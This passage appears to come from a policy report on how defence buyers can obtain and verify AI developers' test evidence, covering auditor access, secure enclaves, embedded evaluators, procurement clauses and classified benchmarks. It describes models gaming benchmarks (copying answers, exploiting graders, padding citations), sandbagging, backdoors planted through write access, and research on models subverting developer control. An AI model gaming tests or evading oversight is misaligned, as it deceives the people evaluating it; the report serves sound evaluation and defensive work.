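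Some evaluators get no access to a model before release, some get less than a week, and a few get more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator may not be able to fix a faulty test and rerun it.

Grey-box access can save some of this time. If the summariser turns "machine components" into "nuclear components" once in 1,000 runs, a black-box tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error. A grey-box tester may be able to read log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and could notice the risk of this error in a single run.

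Researchers define these labels differently. Charnock and colleagues count further training of the model as white-box access, while other researchers who adopted their three levels count it as grey-box. A contract should therefore list what the evaluator may see and do, such as reading raw chains of thought or training a copy of the model.

### What a claim of better testing requires

Black-box access lets an auditor study the model, but the developer's claim is about its tests. If an auditor finds few faults in a summariser, the developer may have caught the others in testing or trained the model so well that there were few to catch, or the auditor may have missed them. AuditBench showed that black-box tools can be very good at finding planted behaviours, but even an excellent search of the finished model doesn't show how the developer tested it. Black-box access is more useful for refuting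 a claim. If the developer says that invented cargoes are extremely rare and the auditor finds ten in an afternoon, something is wrong with the developer's testing or its honesty.

To compare internal testing with published methods, an auditor needs white-box access to the model as well as the developer's test procedures, its unreported runs and its dated list of the faults it found. The auditor could then run published tests on the same version of the model and count the faults that the internal and published tests each found and missed. Many internal tests use activations or modified copies of the model, so the auditor can't rerun them without white-box access. Checking a claim that internal testing beats published methods therefore requires AL3 access and, on the other scale, an audit at AAL-2 or above. At AAL-2, the conclusion would still depend partly on the developer's honesty.

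Even 20 working days may be too few. In that time, a team of three has 480 person-hours, which would be enough to examine ten models at the pace of the UK institute's team in the sandbagging game. The blind comparison needs about 120 models.

A developer could make its list of faults more credible by publishing a cryptographic hash of the list, a short code calculated from the file, before the auditor starts work. Changing a single word of the file changes the code, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code. The developer therefore could not add the auditor's discoveries to the list later and claim to have already known about them. The hash would not prove that the list is complete or that the developer drew up only one.

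### The security objection

Giving auditors access can also make theft easier. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) maps the dangers for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI developers. Google supported the project.

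They identify seven kinds of security risk. An adversary might steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or get round its safeguards. Staff might accidentally leak something. Criminals might steal an evaluator's passwords, or an account might stay open after the evaluation ends. Any of these could help someone use the model as a weapon.

The access-risk matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means the attack would be significantly harder without that access. Some of the ratings follow, with a dash where the matrix gives none.

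| Type of access | Theft of the model | Building a similar one | Tampering | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
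| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Every type of access carries risk. Even someone who can only ask a model questions can collect enough answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change the model's internals (write access) the riskiest type, because an adversary could use it to alter the model's behaviour directly, for example by planting a backdoor that would affect everyone who later used the model.

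The ratings are indicative, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their examples do not involve evaluators. In one that comes close, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers in 2023, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

The matrix weakens the developers' security argument for keeping test records secret. To judge how good the tests are, an auditor mainly needs the test data and results, which Hurel and colleagues rank among the least risky types of access overall. They still rate the danger of an accidental leak as high, and a list of unfixed faults would be useful to an attacker. But developers have a much stronger security reason for guarding their weights than for withholding test records from an auditor.

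Deciding whether to grant write access is harder. In the UK institute's sandbagging game, the most useful method was to train the suspect models further, which requires write access. The auditor could train a separate copy on the developer's machines, and the developer could delete it afterwards so that a backdoor in it would never reach a customer. The auditor could still misuse the copy while it existed, so the developer would need to log the sessions and have the accounts close automatically on a fixed date. Hurel and colleagues recommend both precautions, along with security checks on the evaluators' staff.

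Charnock and colleagues raise two further concerns. An evaluator that works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Developers also have few staff experienced in running such visits, so an audit takes those people away from other work. Companies in other industries ease this burden by appointing one person to manage the auditors.

### Secure rooms

The simplest protection is to have the auditor read documents in a room on the developer's premises and take none away. The auditor leaves phones and laptops outside and uses a temporary account on the developer's computer, and the developer records which files the auditor opens. Banks and drug companies handle inspections similarly. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest admitting only a few members of the audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that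 an AI model could summarise material too secret for any auditor to read, although the auditor would then have to trust the summary.

A secure room protects well against leaks, and the auditor can question staff and follow up on unexpected findings. But the developer owns the computer and chooses the files, so the auditor can report what was on the screen but can't confirm that the material was complete or genuine.

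### Hardware enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner cannot read. It would let a ministry test a summariser on 500 secret reports without showing the developer the reports or seeing the developer's weights.

1. The ministry and the developer agree on a program that runs the model on the reports, grades the summaries and releases only the final score.
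2. The processor loads the program, calculates its hash and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called attestation.
3. Each side checks the signature and confirms that the hash matches the agreed program.
4. The developer sends its weights and the ministry sends its reports, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

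The score then comes with good evidence that the agreed program produced it from the material the two sides supplied. This evidence does not show that the developer supplied the same model it sells. To establish that, the program could also release a hash of the weights, and the service the ministry later uses would need to attest to the same hash. The enclave also does not improve the test itself, so if the program grades summaries badly, the score will still be unreliable.

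Both sides must also trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody finds a way to extract data from the enclave. A frontier model runs on many chips at once, and each needs protection. Charnock and colleagues add that all the parties have to be online at the same time. They expect that such tools must become less burdensome before developers can use them reliably on a large scale.

### Cryptographic proofs

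A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like the hash of the fault list. The ministry sends its test questions. The developer runs the model on them and returns the answers with a mathematical proof that the committed weights generated those answers from those questions. The ministry can check the proof on its own computer without seeing the weights.

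Because the developer commits to the model before it sees the questions, it cannot train that model on them. But it does see them eventually, so this method suits a ministry that wants to check that a score is honest more than one that wants to keep its reports secret.

The proof does not depend on a chip manufacturer's honesty. Like the enclave, it does not show whether the developer sells the committed model or whether the test is any good. The developer could also run a randomised test many times and submit the best result, unless the two sides had fixed the number of runs and the source of the randomness in advance. The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think these methods, too, must become more efficient on large computations.

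Enclaves and proofs can therefore establish that someone ran a stated test on a stated model, but not that the developer's staff chose sensible tests, followed up strange results or stopped an evaluation when an alarm sounded. To check those things, an auditor needs to go inside the company, read documents and talk to people.

### How far outsiders should go

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook focuses on making outside evaluations trustworthy and comparable. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including the principle that a developer should have time to fix problems before publication. This delay is reasonable for a security flaw, but harder to justify for a finding that a test was badly designed, since publishing that endangers nobody.

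The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment as a complement to developers' own testing. Hurel and colleagues list three functions the forum gives such assessment: confirming that the developer's evaluations are sound, checking its safety claims by independent methods, and supplying skills or staff that the developer lacks. A buyer would need the first to believe a claim of better testing.

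Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo Research therefore calls for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with the same access as its employees. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these evaluators start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one.

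The Forum's approach would be enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether a reported score is correct. Apollo Research's argument is stronger on whether internal testing works, because the most damaging failures of 2026 were in how staff responded to the warnings they had.

### What binds developers

Most of the commitments to give auditors access are voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points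 out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and fine a company that refuses. Developers that sign the Code of Practice also commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources. However, the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry might benefit from an EU evaluation of the model inside its summariser, but is unlikely to get one of the summariser itself.

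California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but does not require them to hire an auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Unlike an evaluator invited in by a company, a court can order the company to hand over documents.

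### Embedded evaluators begin work

In early 2026, four developers gave METR access to their best internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. By 15 October, METR also had six employees inside Anthropic with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public.

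Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Excluding the architecture could matter because METR was previously confident in monitors that read the chain of thought partly because of a fact about the models' architecture, and it may be unable to check that fact for a new model.

Anthropic reserves this access for the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly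 and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four assessors, whose terms differ widely.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time | An important limit |
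|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developer's control | Six people for four months | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | Not announced | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results on internal-only models |
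| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Not announced | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions for its team: whether training rewards models for subverting control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI's sandbagging test on Astra gives some reason to doubt that the reasoning would be detectable.

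Critics said that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI must approve those employees in advance, though assessors can ask to speak to others. The company replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate and has given each different terms. The blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of Altman's promise, and thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

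Transluce's project bears most directly on the quality of internal testing because it examines the tests themselves. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will review selected alignment evaluations and assess how well they capture behaviour such as deception. They will have access to raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and at least one internal-only model. OpenAI decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

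Transluce says this is not employee-like access. It resembles AL2 more than AL3, and OpenAI's selection of the evaluations could make its testing look better than it is. A favourable report would show that some of OpenAI's alignment tests are sound, but to show that they are better than published methods, Transluce would also have to run those methods on the same models. It may be able to do this because it can use some of its own tools and evaluations. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

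OpenAI can request redactions from the public report, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version. The committee can press managers to act on findings that the public never sees. An internal audit team would help it do this, because internal auditors work for the company but report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check. The team could examine every evaluation year-round, including after Transluce's six weeks are over. However, internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries, and most of the safety policies that Stelling and colleagues scored did not provide for an internal audit team.

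## How a defence buyer can obtain the developer's evidence

An outside evaluator's report can help a defence ministry, but the ministry has no say in what the evaluator tests or publishes. When it buys a model, it can ask the developer directly for test evidence and make delivery a condition of the contract. The Pentagon has signed agreements with most of the large US developers, so its contracts are a natural place to look for such terms.

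### What the Pentagon has bought

In 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed prototype agreements for AI agents with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to its announcement (CDAO, 2025). The $200 million ceilings are a poor guide to actual spending. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a contract database entry, still showed about $2 million in March 2026, although the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The announcement does not mention testing, and the entry mentions "test and evaluation" only in the name of the budget that paid for the work.

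In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Four of them, Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, run large cloud services. The others are Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI. The Pentagon's press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, gives the permitted purpose as "lawful operational use". It cites as progress that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, within five months. It does not describe how the companies or the department had tested the models.

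The Pentagon's generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, launched with Google's Gemini in December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026) reports that versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined it on 31 August 2026. All three have clearance at Impact Level 5, which means the system hosting them is secure enough for sensitive unclassified data. The clearance does not cover accuracy, so a cleared model can still invent details such as a ship's cargo.

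The full terms of the May agreements are not public. In a letter to the defence secretary dated 6 July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Congress had not received them either (Warren (2026)). She asked for the complete wording of all eight agreements and for the department's method of checking targeting information that AI produces. She asked what internal tests the department runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models for a given use. She also asked why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public, so outsiders had none to test.

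Warren is a critic of the administration, and her letter does not show that the agreements lack test clauses. Some Pentagon contracts call for related material, such as the "risk forecasting" that The Intercept described, but a company can forecast risks without handing over test results. The public documents therefore do not establish whether the Pentagon receives the developers' test evidence, and they contain no clauses that other ministries could copy.

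### What a buyer receives by default

US procurement law encourages the government to buy commercial products on much the same terms as other customers. Under a long-standing rule in its supplement to the federal acquisition regulation, the Pentagon accepts the seller's usual licence for commercial software unless the licence conflicts with procurement law or fails to meet the user's needs. The Pentagon may not require technical information that the seller does not customarily give the public, except information that documents changes made at the government's expense.

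A separate rule covers technical data for other commercial products. Technical data means recorded scientific or technical information, such as drawings and manuals. Here too the government normally receives what the public receives, but it can also get data on a product's form, fit and function. If the public manual is not good enough for military purposes, the government can get the data it needs to install, operate and repair the product.

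Under such rules, the ministry buying the summariser would by default receive the licence, the user documentation and whatever the developer publishes, including the system card. It would usually not receive test plans, transcripts or lists of failures, because the developer paid for the tests and does not give these records to ordinary customers. The rule on technical data has an exception for information needed to operate a product, and a lawyer might argue that this covers the model's weaknesses. The developer could reply that a model is software, so that rule does not apply.

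The traditional federal rule on inspection also favours the seller. Under it, buyers of commercial products rely on the seller's quality assurance instead of government testing before acceptance, unless buyers in that market customarily inspect work in progress. The government has been rewriting its acquisition rules since 2025, so a buyer should check the current wording of all these provisions.

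These are only defaults, and the two sides can agree on more. They need to list each document the developer must deliver, because a right to use test records doesn't by itself require the developer to hand them over. The Pentagon had even more freedom in its 2025 deal with OpenAI, which was an "other transaction" agreement. Congress allows the Pentagon to use such agreements for prototypes, largely outside the normal procurement rules, and the two sides negotiate data rights for each one. The Pentagon could therefore have asked OpenAI for its test results from the start, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

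Such negotiations can be difficult. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes tensions between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and how far the military could use their systems. A developer that fears losing control of its methods will probably resist a demand for "all test data" more than a request for a short list of specific records.

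### Six things to ask for

The table gives a possible list in plain words. A lawyer would need to turn it into contract language, but any ministry could start from it, whatever its national procurement rules.

| Deliverable | What the developer would agree to | Use for the summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Test plans | Provide the model version, settings, number of runs, scoring rule and pass mark for each test, and the date it chose the pass mark | Shows whether the developer set the pass mark after seeing the score |
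| Raw results | Provide the input, output and grade for every run | Lets the ministry work out the error rate for documents like its own |
| Failed tests | List every test that the model failed and every run that the developer stopped, repeated or left out, with reasons | Reveals faults that an average conceals |
| Known limits | State which uses it has tested, which it has not, and where the model does badly | Warns analysts about poor scans or particular languages |
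| Notice of changes | Give 30 days' notice of changes to the weights, standing instructions, filters or tools, and rerun the agreed tests | Tells the ministry when old results stop applying |
| Right to witness or repeat a test | Let the ministry's staff watch any test and rerun a sample that they choose | Checks that the reported results are genuine |

Raw results matter because the developer's test documents may differ from the ministry's. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 documents and finds unsupported statements in ten summaries, a rate of 1%. The raw results show that one of those summaries was of a short document and nine were of long ones, out of 900 short documents and 100 long ones. If 60% of the ministry's reports are long, it should expect a rate of about 5.4% (0.6 × 9% + 0.4 × 0.11%). Code names and lying sources in the reports could raise the rate further.

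If the ministry has the right to repeat a test, it also needs a rule for comparing the two results. Suppose it reruns the test on 1,000 similar documents and finds 20 bad summaries where the developer found ten. The developer may have done nothing wrong, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. With 5,000 documents in each test and the same two rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The contract should therefore set the size of the rerun and the difference that would oblige the developer to investigate.

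Notice of changes already has some support in US policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum does not define "materially", so each contract must define it. A new set of weights would surely count. A developer might not think to report a small change to the model's standing instructions, even though such a change could stop the summariser from copying hedges such as "probably". The contract also needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which should not wait 30 days. The developer could install these at once, report them within a day and rerun the tests afterwards.

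The memorandum also ordered the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. Officials will review them before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain classified. If the Pentagon publishes them, a buyer could require developers to report results in the same format, which would make competing models easier to compare.

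Many ministries will buy a model through a contractor that builds it into a larger product. The US military, for example, used Claude largely through Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. When a ministry buys this way, its contract is with the contractor, which may never have received the developer's test records. The ministry should require the contractor to obtain the same six deliverables from the developer before it chooses the model. *Response to the DOD RFI on Defense Industrial Base Adoption*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends department-wide test standards for the robustness, security and transparency of general-purpose models that reach the Pentagon through its contractors.

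A developer may refuse to provide some of the listed items or insist that the ministry read the records in a secure room. If the ministry can get only two items, it should probably choose the failed tests and notice of changes. Known faults are more likely than clean results to carry over to military use, and without notice of changes the ministry cannot tell whether the rest of its evidence still applies. The ministry should also withhold part of the payment until the records arrive, because the developer has less reason to hurry once it has been paid in full.

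### The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409

The US government can also learn about new models by testing them before release. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for this. The Federal Register published the full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

1. Several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set a threshold.
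2. A developer may ask whether a model it is developing meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that meets it becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They receive early access so that they can, among other things, strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

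Thirty days is about 21 working days, more than most outside evaluators get. BGR, a lobbying firm, reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The scheme could help a US defence buyer because the NSA is part of the Pentagon and might share its results internally. Those results would be useful to a team worried about what an agent could do on its network. But the ministry in our example could not learn from them how often its summariser invents cargoes, because the benchmark covers only hacking. The order provides for access to the model but does not mention the developer's test records. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026)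 suggests that participating companies may face more probing questions about their training data and red-teaming results. It also warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to join.

Little is known about how the scheme works in practice. In August, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House intended to keep the framework secret. About 100 organisations had early access, but the government had not published its criteria for choosing them. De Mooy accepts that the technical details should be classified, but wants the government to publish which kinds of ability trigger a review and how many models it has reviewed. She also cites reports that the administration told CAISI, the government's civilian AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If those reports are correct, allied ministries have lost a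 source of independent evidence.

In *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, proposes reforms to the scheme. Its main criticism is that the NSA helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The agency could miss a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. Developers cannot see the benchmark either, so they cannot tell whether the NSA treats them all alike.

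FAS proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, test each model against the benchmark. The centres would report that the model exceeds the threshold, that it does not, or that the result is unclear. The NSA's director would still make the final decision. FAS suggests a first-year budget of $30 million to $75 million.

This would separate the tester from the official who decides. The centres depend for money on the Pentagon and other agencies rather than on AI developers, but the agencies that now write the benchmark would still write it. A centre might find that the NSA had scored a model wrongly and still have no authority to change a bad test. A ministry faces a similar problem when a developer chooses the pass mark for its own model, so it has good reason to agree on the pass mark before testing starts.

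### Bargaining power after the break with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much pressure a large buyer can apply. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Around the end of February 2026, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, who said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September. Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute.

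The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight. Anthropic sued on 9 March. The five legal claims that Beck lists in Lawfare concern the procedure the government followed and alleged retaliation for the company's views, not access to test evidence.

According to a news report by Sriram, Anthropic argued in part that it had not tested Claude for the two disputed uses and that Claude could not perform them safely. A clause on known limits would put this kind of statement in writing before a purchase. A buyer that wanted the model for an untested use could then pay for the tests, run them itself or choose another product.

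In August a federal district judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless", but a separate case was still pending before an appeals court in September. A buyer can therefore switch to another supplier, but it may lose in court if it also tries to punish the original one.

A threat to change supplier might get a buyer test evidence too, but only if at least one rival is willing to share its raw results. The size of the contract relative to the developer's revenue also matters. Figures in Grimm's *Getting frontier access* imply that Anthropic's annual revenue is about $50 billion, so a $200 million contract would be 0.4% of it. A developer could afford to lose that, though it might still value the prestige and the chance of more government work.

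Changing supplier also makes earlier evidence less useful. Whatever the Pentagon had learned about Claude's faults does not apply directly to ChatGPT or Grok. Michael said that users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. These reports are useful, but like the earlier poll of 25 power users, they don't show which model makes fewer mistakes.

The White House memorandum gives US agencies a stronger threat, because it directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with waivers of up to a year. It also requires agencies to test the AI they adopt, so a buyer could argue that a developer that keeps withholding evidence is obstructing this policy. But the memorandum does not require companies to hand over their own test results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right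 and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) interprets the termination rule as aimed at companies that limit how the government uses their products.

### Buyers outside the United States

A British or German ministry has less bargaining power, and it also depends on decisions in Washington. On 12 June 2026, the US government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the order, which also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Customers in allied countries had no access for 19 days, until 1 July. A ministry halfway through a three-month trial of either model would have had to stop, even if its contract gave it the right to repeat the developer's tests.

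*Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), a University of Surrey white paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, calls the danger of losing access a "foreign kill switch". It recommends that Britain run frontier models on local computers and negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. It also recommends that buyers record the risk in their procurement terms. The paper had not been peer reviewed, but its argument for agreements between governments is sound, because Anthropic could have promised a British ministry uninterrupted service in good faith and still had to obey the US order.

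The US memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system on which US forces depend. Allied forces lack this protection. An agreement between governments could extend a similar promise to them and also cover evidence. For example, the United States might agree to share its classified test results for any model that an allied force uses, and to let the ally finish a test already under way if the United States restricts the model.

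Louise Marie Hurel, who wrote the RUSI commentary and co-wrote the think tank's earlier study of secure access, is more concerned with common standards. She objects that "trusted partner" is a political label that does not describe what a partner may see or do. The EU's powers to examine models at least rest on a published law, whereas the US threshold is classified. She proposes that governments and developers first agree on minimum disclosure rules and a shared vocabulary for access, then turn these into formal standards. This would help smaller buyers, because a developer can easily refuse one ministry's request for records of failed tests but would find it harder to refuse ten ministries that asked for the same records in the same format.

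Grimm suggests using AI security institutes as go-betweens. These government bodies already deal with frontier developers and employ people who understand the models, so he thinks they could secure access to the models for their countries' armed forces and intelligence agencies. OpenAI gave Britain's institute unreleased safeguards and helpful-only models to test, which supports his case. Germany announced its own institute in June 2026. But Grimm's proposal only covers access to the models, so a ministry would have to ask for the evidence as well. An institute's agreement with a developer may forbid it to pass on what it learns, and its tests of biological misuse or hacking will not cover the summariser. The ministry should make sure any new agreement lets the institute share relevant findings with the armed forces.

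For secret work, Grimm proposes that developers install their models on computers inside the buyer's country, with no connection to outside networks. He compares this with Trident, the nuclear missile system that Britain controls but needs American help to maintain. A sudden cut-off would do less damage, because the installed model could keep running. The arrangement would also help testers, since the model could not change without the ministry's knowledge. However, fixes would arrive late, and the US government could still block new versions. The developer would also have to trust a foreign government with the model's weights, which Anthropic, for one, says it does not share.

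An open-weight model from another country would give the ministry a fallback that no developer can switch off. Woodward and Rogoyski see a limit to this too, because the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it did so and asked its allies to follow, it would control both their main supply and their fallback. A ministry that downloads such a model also has no contract with the developer, so it has no right to any of the six deliverables and would have to produce most of the evidence itself.

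## How a defence buyer can test for itself

A ministry that tests a model itself can test for the failures that matter to it and doesn't have to rely on the seller's results. It needs reports that the developer has never seen, software to run and score the tests, and people who can tell a good summary from a bad one. In February 2026, the US Defense Intelligence Agency issued its *Artificial Intelligence Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEVV) Capability Request for Information*, asking companies what help they could offer with such testing.

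### Mystic Depot

In March the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence invited proposals for a programme called Mystic Depot. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness' to standardize testing* (2026) reports that they wanted an evaluation harness and a set of government benchmarks. An evaluation harness is software that gives a model its tasks, records what it does and scores the results.

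The harness must work with any supplier's model, so that officials can test three summarisers on the same reports with the same scoring. It must run on secret networks, including some with no outside connection, so the model has to be installed where the data is held. It must also simulate slow or broken communications, attack the model automatically with hostile prompts, and test new models as they arrive. Peck, a defence journalist, also quotes a requirement that the system give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This is hard to achieve. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models with software built for Claude, two of the models made mistakes in using tools, probably because of the software.

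For the benchmarks, companies had to propose a method that works for unclassified, secret and top secret tasks. According to ExecutiveGov, the method should identify the abilities a mission needs, break them into measurable tasks, and set those tasks in realistic scenarios. For the summariser, the ability might be accurate reporting on ships, the task might be to name every cargo, and the scenario might include two contradictory manifests. The method should also use open models to set a baseline. An open-weight model suits this purpose because testers can keep an unchanged copy and rerun it years later.

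The harness must also compare analysts working alone, the AI working alone, and analysts using the AI. Suppose analysts alone make four errors per hundred summaries, the AI alone makes six, and analysts using the AI make five. The ministry would then have to decide whether the time saved by using the AI is worth one more error per hundred. Without testing analysts alone, it would see only that analysts using the AI made fewer errors than the AI alone, and might wrongly conclude that the AI had made its summaries more accurate. No analyst should summarise the same report twice, so half of them could use the AI for the first batch of reports and the other half for the second.

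Companies had 13 days to respond, until 24 March. The government does not seem to have announced an award, although it may have made one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* had already pointed out that the Pentagon lacked standard safety benchmarks, especially for open-ended uses. It proposed a benchmarking hub led by the Defense Innovation Unit and the Pentagon's AI office.

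### How models and suppliers game a benchmark

A model games a benchmark when it gets a high score without using the ability the benchmark measures. CAISI found several examples in transcripts of coding and hacking tests. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, divides them into two kinds. In solution contamination, the model gets the answer, for instance from an online walkthrough of a hacking exercise. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring, for instance by crashing a server when the task was to break into it through a particular flaw.

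An agent that summarises reports from the ministry's archive could cheat in two ways. If the archive also holds an analyst's summary from last year, the agent can copy it. If the scorer counts how many statements have a citation, the agent can cite a passage for every statement, whether or not the passage supports it. The testers can remove old summaries from the test copy of the archive and have people check a sample of the citations. They should also read the records of the highest-scoring runs, since some of those may have involved cheating.

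Suppliers can also game a benchmark without seeing the questions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a supplier submits 20 versions of a model that would each succeed on 80% of such tasks in the long run. The best of the 20 will typically score about 87% by luck. The Mystic Depot notice asks companies for "gaming resistance" without prescribing how to achieve it. Limiting submissions would be an easy first step, and the ministry could also retest the winner on fresh tasks.

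### Test data that developers have not seen

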